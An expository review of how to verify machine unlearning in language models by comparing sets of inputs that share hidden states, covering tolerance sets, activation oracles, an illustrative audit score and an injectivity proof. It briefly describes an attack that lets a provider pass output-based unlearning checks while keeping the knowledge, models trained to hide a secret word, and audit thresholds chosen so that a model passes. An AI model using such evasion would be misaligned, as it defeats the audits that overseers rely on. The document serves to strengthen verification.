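# Using sets of inputs with identical representations to verify machine unlearning

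## What unlearning must show, and what it means for a model not to tell inputs apart

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data or knowledge had never been part of its training. Interest in it began with privacy. European data-protection law lets people demand that companies delete their personal data, and many researchers think this right covers models trained on the data, though Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this legal reading is still in dispute. Developers of large language models have since turned to the same methods to remove hazardous knowledge or keep a model from reproducing copyrighted work.

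Anyone who unlearns something from a model has to show that it worked. Testers usually ask the model about the material it was meant to forget and count how often it answers correctly. But a model that no longer produces a fact may still store it, with only the output blocked. A stronger check would examine the intermediate vectors the model computes. It would find sets of inputs that share a vector, which the model therefore cannot tell apart, and infer from those sets whether the knowledge is gone. As of December 2026, no published study has run this check from end to end on an unlearned model. Its parts exist in separate work on image recognition, perception and language models, and the case for the check depends on how well those parts work together.

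### The retrained reference

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) sets out the problem in the usual terms. A developer has trained a model on a dataset. The forget set is the part to remove, and the retain set is the rest. The retrained reference is a model trained in the same way on the retain set alone. Unlearning alters the original model, and it succeeds to the extent that the altered model behaves like the reference. Because training involves random starting weights and a random order of examples, retraining can produce many different models. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, therefore calls unlearning exact when the altered model follows the same distribution as models trained on the retain set, and approximate when it only comes close, either in its parameters or in its behaviour. Retraining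 a large language model is usually too expensive, so practical methods are approximate.

Definitions of unlearning are looser when the aim is to remove hazardous capabilities. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) points out that the forget set is then a curated sample of what the model should be unable to do, and need not be part of the training data. The paper's reference model is trained on data that contains no directly related material.

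Suppose a developer trains a language model on a large amount of text that includes four facts: Ana and Ben were born in Rome, and Cleo and Dov were born in Oslo. The developer later wants to remove the birthplaces from the model, so these four facts are the forget set. The retrained reference, or never-taught model, is trained only on the other text. It can still read the four names, but it can only guess where Ana was born.

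### Removal and suppression

If the developer's altered model also guesses, it may no longer hold the birthplaces (removal), or it may still hold them but not express them (suppression). This concern is nearly as old as unlearning for deep networks. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) imagined a system for reading handwritten digits whose operator deletes the output for "9", so that the system reads every 9 as some other digit. The system could still contain everything it had learned about 9s. Their own, much stricter standard for forgetting was that no calculation on the network's weights should reveal whether the forgotten data was used in training.

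Bogen and colleagues use "machine unlearning" for two goals, removing the effect of training data from a model and keeping unwanted content out of its outputs, and they argue that achieving either one does not guarantee the other. Retraining without any picture of Spiderman would count as full removal, yet the new model might still draw something very like Spiderman from what it learned elsewhere. A retrained model is therefore a standard for data removal, but matching it does not show that a model can no longer produce the unwanted content. Golatkar and colleagues had made a related point about faces. Anyone can infer, without consulting the model, that the people in a deleted set of photographs probably had two eyes, so what matters is the information the model reveals beyond what the retained data would have supplied.

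Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the updates don't shrink as unlearning continues. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon loses its other abilities and produces gibberish.

Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO), a replacement for gradient ascent, minimises the average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over the forget set. Here p is the probability the current model gives to the answer it should forget, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. As p falls below p₀, the training updates weaken, which greatly slows the damage to the model. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

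Both objectives refer only to output probabilities. A change anywhere in the network that lowers p will satisfy them, whether it erases the fact or adds a late step that masks it. (Other methods, among them Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, act on the internal vectors directly.)

Outputs also can't show afterwards which of the two happened. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, write a classifier as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns the input x into an internal vector and g, the head, turns that vector into a prediction. They prove that an unlearned model can agree with the retrained one on every example in the dataset while its internal vectors follow a different distribution. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, exploit the same gap in an attack that lets a provider pass output-based checks while leaving the internal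 computation unchanged.

The theorem needs careful reading, however, because a difference in internal vectors is weak evidence of leftover knowledge. Doubling every internal vector and halving the weights of a linear head changes the vectors but not the predictions, and nobody would say that the doubled model retains more knowledge. Doubling also doesn't change which inputs share a vector, and neither does rotating the vectors or any other relabelling that keeps distinct vectors distinct. This is a good reason to study sets of inputs that share a vector instead of distances between models.

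### Inputs that share a hidden state

A neural network computes in layers. A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each layer computes one vector for each token position. That vector is the hidden state, also called the representation or activation. Write h_l(x) for the state that input x produces at layer l. Two inputs x and x′ belong to the same identical-representation set at layer l if

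h_l(x) = h_l(x′).

Every input belongs to exactly one such set. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) define the same kind of set in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* and call it a layer's pre-image. They note that it has more than one member whenever the layers up to that point discard information, as the common ReLU step can do by turning every negative number into zero.

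In the example, let the hidden state be two numbers, a name code from 1 to 4 and a city code that is +2 for Rome and −2 for Oslo. The top of the network answers "Rome" if the city code is positive, "Oslo" if it is negative, and either with equal probability if it is zero. The taught model gives Ana (1, 2), Ben (2, 2), Cleo (3, −2) and Dov (4, −2). The never-taught model encodes the names but not the cities, giving (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). Suppose an unlearning method drives all four people to the single state (9, 9). This is a collapse, in which many different forget inputs end up at almost the same state.

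The idea is appealing because two inputs with the same representation at one layer must produce the same output. Everything after layer l is a function of the state at that layer, h_l(x), so f(x) = g_l(h_l(x)), where g_l stands for the remaining layers. If h_l(x) = h_l(x′), then f(x) = f(x′). Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that once two inputs to a feedforward network have the same representation, no later stage can recover the difference, so the sets of inputs with identical representations can grow from one layer to the next but never shrink.

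Suppose the two inputs have different correct answers, Rome for Ana and Oslo for Cleo. The collapsed model must give both inputs the same probability for Rome and the same probability for Oslo. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average probability of a correct answer over the pair is at most one half. The shared state guarantees only that the answers agree. With the state (9, 9), the toy network answers "Rome" for everyone, which is right for Ana and Ben by luck.

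Identical states are stronger evidence than a failed attempt to extract the fact. If a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes hidden states as its input) fails to find Ana's city, a better probe might still succeed. But if Ana and Cleo have exactly the same state at some layer, no probe can tell them apart at that layer, and neither can any replacement for the layers above.

For language models, the argument holds only if the states match at every token position that later layers read. The layers of a transformer, the usual architecture, draw on the states at earlier positions as well as the current one. Two prompts, "Ana was born in" and "Cleo was born in", might produce the same state at the word "in" but different states at the names. Later layers could then use the states at the names to distinguish the prompts. Connections that skip a layer cause the same problem, and for networks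 that have them, Feather and colleagues matched states only at stages where all the branches come together.

Jacobsen and colleagues treated shared states as a defect. Their "invariance-based adversarial example" is an input with the same activations as another but a different correct answer, as with Ana and Cleo in the collapsed model. A classifier with many such inputs does not respond to differences that should change its answer. Unlearning by collapse deliberately creates this defect for a chosen subject, while others try to remove it through training.

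### What a shared state leaves open

Even when states at layer l are identical, the weights may still hold a trace of the fact. The collapsed model may well compute (1, 2) for Ana at some lower layer and overwrite it with (9, 9) at a later one. Since sets of inputs with identical states can only grow through the network, inputs that merge at a late layer may have been fully separate at every earlier layer, and the weights that produced the city code may be unchanged. Identical states at layer l therefore fall far short of the standard that Golatkar and colleagues set, which requires that nothing computed from the weights reveal the forgotten data.

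The sets also concern particular inputs, so merging Ana with Cleo for the wording "Ana was born in" does not show that they are merged for "Ana's home town is". *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) shows how much this can matter, although it measured outputs and not hidden states. Yang and Yeung taught small language models invented facts, applied several unlearning methods, and compared the results with models retrained without those facts. Among candidates that looked adequate on the phrasings used in training, prediction loss on new paraphrases of the forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below that of a model that had never learned them. Lower loss means better prediction (a nat is a unit of log-probability), so the facts were still accessible through other wordings.

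A merger is a property of the current weights, so further training can undo it. If an attacker retrains only the layers above l, Ana and Cleo stay merged, because those layers still receive identical states. If the attacker retrains the layers below, h_l itself changes and can give Ana and Cleo different states again, perhaps quickly if the computations that used to distinguish them are still in place. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem with matching outputs. They trained a model that had the unwanted capability until its outputs matched those of a never-taught model almost perfectly, then trained both on forget data. The matched model recovered the capability much faster. Nobody has shown that matching hidden states would protect a model any better.

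### Which grouping counts as forgetting

Using the test to rank models by how many forget inputs they merge is a mistake, as the example of the four people shows. We can add a suppressed model to those already described. It keeps the taught states in its lower layers and sets the city code to zero at the top.

| Model | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dov | Sets, full state | Sets, city code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
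| Taught | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, −2) | (4, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| Never-taught | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Collapsed | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, 9) | 1 | 1 |
| Suppressed, lower layer | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, −2) | (4, −2) | 4 | 2 |
| Suppressed, top layer | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | (4, 0) | 4 | 1 |

On the full state, the taught model and the never-taught model both separate all four people, giving four sets with one member each. The exact test gives the same result for both because a model can tell Ana from Cleo by name without containing any information about where either was born. Only the collapsed model gives a different result.

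At a site that carries only the city code, however, the taught model has two sets, {Ana, Ben} and {Cleo, Dov}, and the never-taught model has one. The suppressed model has two sets in the lower layers and one in the top layer, so a tester who examined only the top layer would pass it. Comparing the sets also exposes a model that has learned to give the wrong answer every time, with a city code of −2 for Ana and Ben and +2 for Cleo and Dov. Its accuracy is zero, lower than guessing, but it has the same two sets as the taught model.

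The composition argument needs the whole state, and the narrower site, the city code, is only part of it. A model with a single set on the city code still has the name codes, and a later layer could contain a table that turns 1 into Rome. So the argument is a proof only at the whole state, where the taught model cannot be distinguished from the never-taught one. The two can be distinguished at the city code, but a result there is only evidence. This is an inference from the toy example, but it does not depend on having four people or two numbers.

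An unlearned model should group inputs as the retrained reference does at each site and layer. Here, that means grouping them together on the city code and keeping them apart on the names. The collapsed model matches the reference on the city code but fails on the names because it can no longer tell four people apart, a loss the request did not include. No one has tested this target directly as a criterion for sets, though measurements on real networks support the reasoning behind it.

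The clearest results come from *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026), which studied image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, they retrained a network without one of the classes. It never gave the missing class as its answer, so its output accuracy on those pictures was 0%. Yet a linear probe on its last hidden layer picked out the class with 77% accuracy, against 94% for the original network. Evidently, features learned from the other nine classes also help to recognise the tenth. NegGrad+, a method that combines gradient ascent with continued training on the retain set, lowered the probe's accuracy to 67%. If less separation always meant better forgetting, NegGrad+ would have beaten a network never trained on the class. Gao and colleagues present lower probe accuracy as an improvement in their own proposed method, but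 their result for the retrained network suggests that probe accuracy can be too low.

*RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) turns the two-sided view into a score. For each forgotten record, it finds the retained record with the most similar hidden states, then ranks that similarity among the corresponding similarities for retained records. A rank of 0.50 counts as success. A higher rank suggests leftover memory, and a lower one suggests that unlearning pushed the record further away than retraining would have. The 0.50 target is an assumption about where a properly forgotten record should rank, so the score takes less computation than retraining but provides weaker evidence. Yang and Yeung found this kind of overshoot in outputs as well, with gradient ascent and NPO raising the loss on the forgotten facts far above that of the retrained model.

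The published method closest to a set-based check is the verifier that Zhou and colleagues built for image classifiers. One of its four measures lists the nearest neighbours of each forgotten image in hidden-state space, before and after unlearning, and calculates how much the two lists overlap. Like an identical-representation set, this measure concerns which inputs are grouped together. But it compares the unlearned model with the original model, using retained images to control for general drift. A large change from the original does not show that the model has reached the reference, since the collapsed model in the example has also changed enormously.

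Using the reference is difficult because retraining does not give the same model twice. Yong and colleagues trained ten reference networks that differed only in their random seeds. On the forgotten class, the average similarity between the hidden states of retrained networks was 0.80, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. In Yang and Yeung's language models, independent retrainings moved the scores of individual facts by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile. A tester would therefore need several reference models and could reasonably require only the groupings they all share.

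The example of the four people has a real counterpart in Kaleem's *Compared to What?* (2026). Kaleem invented 156 people, assigned each a birth city from a list of twelve that includes Rome and Oslo, and trained small language models on some of them. The study has a taught model, a never-taught model, and suppressed models, which Kaleem unlearned with their lower layers frozen so that their lower states are identical to the taught model's. Asking about the forgotten people barely distinguished the suppressed models from the never-taught one. Kaleem did not compare sets of inputs, but someone could do so with these models.

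Unlike the example, a real network has no coordinate labelled "city", so the tester has to find the part of the state that carries the fact. Language models also almost never give two prompts exactly the same state, so the tester has to use tolerance sets, which contain the inputs whose states lie within a chosen distance of a given state.

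## Reading a hidden state from the inputs that produce it

One way to find out what a hidden state encodes is to look for other inputs that produce nearly the same state. Suppose that "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" produce almost the same vector somewhere in a network, while sentences about anyone else produce distant vectors. That vector then encodes that the subject is John, but nothing about leave or dogs. *InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a working method for transformers. The paper did not apply the method to unlearning, but it could also be applied there. If inputs about people born in many different places produce nearly the same state as an input about Ana, that state does not encode her birthplace.

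### From an exact match to a tolerance

Let x_q be the input under study, f the function that computes the vector at a chosen site, and z_q = f(x_q) the resulting vector. The tolerance set is

B(z_q, ε) = { x ∈ X : D(f(x), z_q) ≤ ε },

where X is the collection of allowed inputs, D is a measure of distance and ε is the threshold. A text has a vector at every token position, so it belongs to the set if its vector at any position lies within ε of z_q. Setting ε to zero gives back the identical-representation set. Huang and colleagues allow a margin because later parts of a network can use a large difference between two vectors more easily than a tiny one.

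Huang and colleagues used two measures of distance and set the threshold ε to 0.1 in their three main studies. Normalised Euclidean distance is ‖z − z_q‖ / ‖z_q‖, so at this threshold z can differ from z_q by at most a tenth of z_q's length. Cosine distance is 1 − (z · z_q) / (‖z‖ ‖z_q‖), which depends only on the angle between the vectors, so the same threshold allows angles of up to about 26 degrees.

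The margin weakens the argument from composition, because two inputs whose states are similar but not identical can produce different outputs. If the remaining layers stretch distances by a factor of at most L, outputs from states a distance d apart differ by at most L·d, and L can be large in a deep network. Tolerance sets also overlap. Ana's state may be within ε of Ben's, and Ben's within ε of Cleo's, while Ana's is more than ε from Cleo's.

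### How the method finds members

Nobody can test every possible text, because the number of texts grows exponentially with length. Huang and colleagues therefore train a second network, a small language model called the decoder, to propose candidates. They run the original model on many inputs, store each vector with the input that produced it, and train the decoder to reproduce the input from the vector.

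To study a new vector z_q, they give it to the decoder and sample many texts. A decoder trained to reproduce one exact input produces samples that vary too little, so they sample more randomly and add noise to z_q. They then run each candidate through the original model, measure the distance between z_q and the hidden state at each position, and keep the smallest distance. Candidates for which this distance is within ε are members. A person then compares the members with the rejects, looking for features that only the members have in common.

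A linear probe tests for a property that someone chose in advance, but a list of the inputs that produce the same hidden state can reveal a property nobody thought to look for.

### A model that counts letters

The clearest demonstration uses a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Its inputs look like "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8". The string before the bar contains three different letters, each appearing one to nine times. The letter after the bar is the target, and the model must predict the final digit, which is the number of times the target appears before the bar. Huang and colleagues generated 1.56 million such strings and trained the model on three quarters of them. It answered 99.53% of the rest correctly.

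One of their queries has the target "g", which appears three times. They first examined the state at the target letter in the first layer, after the attention step but before the feed-forward step. Every member of the tolerance set had "g" as its target, but some strings with four g's lay closer to the query than a string with three. The feed-forward step separated the counts more clearly, leaving only strings with three g's in the set and moving those with four much further away.

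In the second layer, the attention head at the colon copies information from the target letter. The inputs in the set for this head's output still had a count of three, but their targets were now "c", "m" and other letters. The output retained the count, but Huang and colleagues say that the letter's identity was largely, though not completely, gone.

They checked this account by activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run and measures the effect on the answer. The second run used a string with one letter changed. Replacing the first-layer head's output at the target letter accounted for the whole change in the answer, and so did replacing the second-layer head's output at the colon. Replacing both had almost no more effect than replacing one, as expected if the count travels along a single path. Patching with strings that differed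 in more ways showed that the model also uses the length of the string as a rough clue to the count. Consistent with this, the members of the tolerance sets at the colon were roughly as long as the query.

Two conclusions about unlearning follow, though Huang and colleagues do not draw them. A tester who looked only at the colon would find "g" and "m" merged and might conclude that the model had lost the letter, even though the first layer still separates the two. The feed-forward step also shows that tolerance sets, unlike exact ones, can shrink from one layer to the next, because a later step can pull apart inputs that had nearly merged. A tester who uses a tolerance therefore has to check the later layers too.

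### Names and facts in GPT-2

Huang and colleagues next applied the method to GPT-2 small, a language model trained on ordinary text. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads involved in this task and what each one does. The tolerance sets led to a different reading for only three of the 26. For a head that passes on the recipient's name, for example, every input in one set had "Justin" as the recipient.

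A preliminary study of factual recall comes closest to unlearning. Huang and colleagues examined 25 attention heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using prompts to be completed with a fact, such as "LGA 775 is created by" (the answer is Intel). Some heads carried only the relation, so inputs with the same representation all contained "developed by" or a similar phrase. Other heads carried something about the subject. For example, the subjects in one set were all connected with the Philippines and included a city, a television programme and a broadcaster.

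One such set exposed a mistake in the model. Its members were subjects connected with Canada, including York University in Toronto. The set excluded the University of York, in England, but included the abbreviation "U of York". When Huang and colleagues prompted the model with "U of York is located in", its most likely next words included Toronto, Canada and Scarborough. The set had correctly indicated that the model falsely associates "U of York" with Canada.

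This is the sort of content an unlearning audit would look for, but the evidence is limited. The decoder rarely produced enough varied members within ε = 0.1, so Huang and colleagues raised ε to 0.25. In their routine check of decoder quality, 36% of samples fell inside the set, compared with 88.6% for a small model that adds three-digit numbers. The heads also tended to carry a subject's most prominent attribute rather than the one the prompt was about. In one case the prompt was about who owned something, but the head carried the information that it had to do with audio. A head that reads Ana's name might likewise carry her profession, so failing to find her birthplace there would be little evidence that the rest of the network lacks it.

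### Missed inputs and the choice of ε

The original model's vectors determine which inputs belong to a tolerance set, so no false member can enter it. However, the method doesn't guarantee that the decoder will propose every true member. Huang and colleagues tested for such omissions in the addition task by listing all 810,000 possible inputs and calculating how likely the decoder was to produce each one. For the eight vectors they examined, every member had a reasonable chance of appearing, though members near the edge of the set became much more likely to appear with extra noise or randomness. This test is impossible for a language model, because nobody can list all the sentences it might receive. Researchers can instead write inputs that would refute the proposed reading and check that they fall outside the set, as they always did in these experiments.

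Missed members usually make a state look more informative than it is. Suppose people from twelve cities share Ana's state in an unlearned model, but the decoder proposes only those born in Rome. The tester will conclude that the state encodes Rome, which is a false alarm about unlearning that worked. A threshold that is too large has the opposite effect. It admits people whose states later layers can easily tell apart, the birthplace seems to have vanished, and the result is a false pass. Where the forgotten material is hazardous, the false pass is the worse error. (The first rule has an exception. A decoder that missed mainly the people from Rome would make the state look less informative, and could also cause a false pass.)

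Too small a threshold makes a state seem to hold information that the model does not use. At the plus sign in the addition task, the largest distance between any two states was 0.0184, so at a threshold of 0.1 every possible input belongs to the set. Replacing the state with its average left the model's answers practically unchanged. Yet the ten or so inputs nearest to one query all began with the digits 9 and 8, or nearly so, which on its own suggests that the state encodes those digits. The same caution applies to any audit that looks only at a state's nearest neighbours, because every state has some, even at a site where the differences between states have no effect.

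Between these extremes, the threshold sets how much detail the tester sees. For one string in the counting task, a strict threshold revealed the count, the approximate length and a target of either "t" or "m", while a looser one revealed only the count and the length. The distance measure also matters. In GPT-2 small, which uses vectors of 768 numbers compared with 64 and 32 in the small models, a threshold of 0.1 on normalised Euclidean distance sometimes left the set empty. With a threshold of 0.4, Huang and colleagues obtained the same readings as with cosine distance at 0.1.

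They look at the distances first, choose a threshold that summarises them well, and adjust it if the resulting account of the model seems implausible. This is reasonable for exploration, especially when causal experiments will follow. In an audit, however, it would let the tester, or the developer paying for the test, pick whichever threshold produces a pass.

The collection X can mislead in a similar way. One of the three disputed heads in GPT-2 small seemed to hold almost no information. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may detect whether a sentence has the two-name pattern. All their candidate inputs had that pattern, so they could not have seen this. An audit that samples only questions about birthplaces would likewise miss whatever those questions have in common.

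### Other ways to find matching inputs

A tester who already has a list of relevant inputs doesn't need a decoder. They can compute the state of every input on the list and search for the state closest to the one being read. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) compares such a search with a trained inverter, a network that maps a state of GPT-2 small directly to the text that produced it. The search finds a match if and only if its list contains one.

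For images, a tester can create matches by gradient descent. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) starts from an image x₀ and adjusts its pixels to reduce ½‖f(x) − f(x_target)‖², half the squared distance between its final representation and that of a target image. The changes to the pixels were too small to see. The resulting pairs of images show quite different things but have almost identical representations, and a standard classifier gave both images in a pair the same label.

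Jacobsen and colleagues obtained exact matches by building a network that can run backwards. They combined the class scores from one image with all the remaining coordinates from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second but received exactly the first one's probabilities for all 1,000 classes. They found the same weakness in ResNet152, an ordinary image classifier, by using gradients to match its scores approximately.

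These results cast doubt on unlearning audits that rely on optimised inputs. If gradient descent can match the representations of almost any pair of images in a network that has forgotten nothing, a match in an unlearned network is not evidence of forgetting. A decoder trained on ordinary inputs is more likely to produce inputs like those the model will receive in use.

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, used gradients to reconstruct inputs from hidden states they had deliberately disturbed. In the image classifier VGG19, they added noise to a state until its correlation distance from the original was 0.7 (0 means perfectly correlated and 1 means uncorrelated). In the lower and middle layers, they could still reconstruct the image to within 0.1. A state can therefore change a lot and keep its information, so a large shift in Ana's state after unlearning does not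 mean that her birthplace is gone.

Another approach uses the Jacobian, the matrix J that describes how each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) computes JᵀJ at the current input and finds its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. To a first approximation, a small step along one of these eigenvectors leaves the output unchanged. Repeating the calculation after each step traces a path through inputs that give approximately the same output. The time for each step grows with the cube of the input's dimension. For text, the path runs through continuous vectors that match no actual word and must be translated back into words. The path also stays within one connected region, so it might never get from Ana to Cleo even if the model gives both the same output.

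### Readers that answer in words

Instead of using sets of inputs, a tester could also use a model trained to report what a hidden state contains. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned copies of language models to accept hidden states as part of a prompt and answer questions about them in plain language. The oracles' full training set had about a million examples of three tasks: describing the instructions behind a conversation, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the point where a state came from.

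The test most like an unlearning audit used 20 versions of Google's Gemma model. Researchers had previously trained each version to hint at one secret word without writing it. The oracle was not trained on states from any fine-tuned model, but it identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. These models resemble suppressed models because they contain a word they do not output. However, their developers trained them to use the word while hiding it, whereas an unlearning method tries to make a model stop using the fact.

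An oracle's answer comes with no equivalent of the second run through the original model, and its failures can be selective. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, repeated the secret-word test with five words and Qwen3-8B. They expected an oracle trained on states from a secret-keeping model to read that model especially well. In the clearest comparison, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret and only 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret.

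The oracle still encoded the word but failed to put it into words. A linear probe could pick the word out of the oracle's hidden states, and undoing the fine-tuning in a few of the oracle's middle layers made the correct answer much more probable again. An auditor who trained an oracle on an unlearned model might therefore make the oracle unable to report the fact being tested, and mistake that failure for evidence that the fact was removed. InversionView's decoder is also a trained network and could develop the same fault, but the fault could only leave some members out of the set.

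### An illustrative audit

As of December 2026, no published study has sampled tolerance sets from an unlearned language model and compared them with those of a retrained one. The internal tests reviewed in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) rely on patching, probes, similarity between layers and translation of weights into words. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) looks for suppressed knowledge by measuring how fragmented a model's activations are.

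Two studies do something similar with a model's outputs instead of its hidden states. *REMIND* (2025) reports that an unlearned model's prediction loss hardly changes across small variations of a forgotten sentence. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reconstructs typical inputs for each class from an image classifier's outputs, on the reasoning that reconstruction should fail for a class the model has forgotten.

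The following procedure is an illustration, not an established test. It assumes a set of invented people, each born in one of twelve cities, and three models: the original, the unlearned model and the retrained reference.

1. Choose the site and the threshold before looking at any forgotten person. People in the retain set can guide the choice, because their tolerance sets should still group them by city in the unlearned model.
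2. Record each forgotten person's state in all three models, using wordings that played no part in the unlearning.
3. Sample candidates with a separate decoder for each model, and add every person on the list. Run each candidate through the model in question and keep those within ε.
4. Remove the person under study from the set, count every other person once, and calculate the share born in the same city.
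5. Average these shares over the forgotten people, and report how many members the sets had and how many sets were empty.

For forgotten people F, with B_q standing for the set around person q after step 4, the score is

S = (1/|F|) · Σ_q |{p ∈ B_q : city(p) = city(q)}| / |B_q|,

leaving out people whose sets are empty. If the twelve cities are equally common and the state carries no information about them, the score should be close to 1/12, or 8.3%. With a short list the exact figure is a little lower, because the person under study no longer counts. For 156 people, 13 from each city, it is 12/155, or 7.7%.

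The removal in step 4 is essential because different wordings of a question about Ana may well give similar states in any model that can read her name, and they all have the same correct answer. Counting them would give even the retrained model a high score. The new wordings in step 2 guard against the opposite error, which is missing facts the model still has. When Yang and Yeung tested candidates from methods that train on prediction loss, including gradient ascent and NPO, they rejected 77% to 87% because the facts were still accessible through new wordings.

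The four people from the earlier example show how the score behaves. Their states are in the earlier table, where the first number is a name code and the second is a city code. Each person shares a city with one of the other three, so chance is 1/3. The average scores using ordinary, unnormalised distance are as follows.

| Threshold ε | Taught | Never-taught | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all sets empty | all sets empty | 1/3 |
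| 1.5 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Only a threshold of 3.5 gives the right answer for both the taught and the never-taught model. At 5.5 the taught model scores no better than chance, which is the false pass described above. At 1.5 the never-taught model scores 3/4 without any information about cities, because people from the same city happen to have neighbouring name codes. Something similar could happen in a real model if Italian-sounding names sit close together. A verifier should therefore compare the unlearned model's score with the retrained model's at several thresholds, not just with chance.

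The collapsed model scores exactly 1/3 throughout, so it would pass a check based on the score alone. Its collapse shows in the size of its sets. At a threshold of 0.5, it still groups all four people together, while the never-taught model separates them.

It is harder to choose the site with an example this small. The proof that merged inputs must get the same answer requires their hidden states to match at every token position that later layers read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests how well a trained network can reconstruct a text from the hidden states of Llama 3. The network often produced a text with a similar meaning and structure but different details when given a single state, and recovered the text almost word for word when given the states at all positions. Matching a single position may thus give a tester a varied set of inputs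 but no proof that they must get the same answer, while matching every position may leave little in the set besides the original prompt.

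## Language models almost never give two prompts the same state

Exact matching leaves only the original prompt in the set. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that a standard language model gives every prompt a different hidden state, even at the last token position alone, with probability one over the model's random starting weights. A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output.

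This is surprising because individual parts of a transformer discard information. Its normalisation step, for example, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the output. But a model receives only finitely many prompts, and the theorem shows that the vectors they produce almost never differ only in the information that gets discarded.

### Why collisions have probability zero

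Let r(s; θ) be the last layer's state at the last token of prompt s, in a model with parameters θ. The proof begins with two fixed prompts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly where h(θ) = 0. Every step of a standard transformer is a real-analytic function of the parameters, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near any point. Combining such functions gives another one, so h is real-analytic too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. So if even one choice of parameters gives the two prompts different states, they collide only on a set of measure zero.

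For every pair of prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that give the two prompts different last states. If the prompts end in different tokens, they switch off all the layers, so that the last state is the vector the model looks up for the last token, and give the two tokens different vectors. If the prompts differ only earlier, like "Ana was born in" and "Cleo was born in", they set one attention head to copy information from the first difference to the last position. The weights that make a given pair collide form a set of measure zero, and the union of finitely many such sets also has measure zero, so random starting weights from any continuous distribution avoid every collision with probability one.

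Training might still move the weights into the collision set. One step of gradient descent is the map φ(θ) = θ − η∇ℒ(θ), where ℒ is the loss and η the step size. To produce a collision with positive probability, this map would have to flatten a region that has volume into a set that has none. It can do so only where the determinant of I − η∇²ℒ(θ) is zero. The determinant is also real-analytic, so one point where it isn't zero is enough. At θ = 0 it equals

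(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d,

where d is the number of entries in the state and w is the difference between a uniform guess over the vocabulary and the target distribution. The length of w is always below 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. After each step the weights still have a continuous distribution, and still avoid the collision set.

The proof assumes exact real numbers, a finite number of training steps and smooth activation functions. All 18 model families that Nikolaou and colleagues checked use smooth activations. The proof doesn't cover the older ReLU function, which has a kink at zero. Someone can also build a collision by hand by giving two tokens the same embedding (the vector the model looks up for a token). Prompts that differ only in those tokens then get the same states. An unlearning method that overwrote one name's embedding with another's would create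 such a collision, but ordinary training would not.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models, counting two states as a collision if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They found no collisions at any layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared all the resulting states. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and none collided.

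In another test, they put 10,000 different passages before the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word was "dog" each time, but the states were all different. The table gives the smallest distances they found between states.

| Model | Mixed prompts, first layer | Mixed prompts, middle layer | Mixed prompts, last layer | "Dog" prompts, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
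| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 | 6.227 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 | 3.494 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 | 18.913 |

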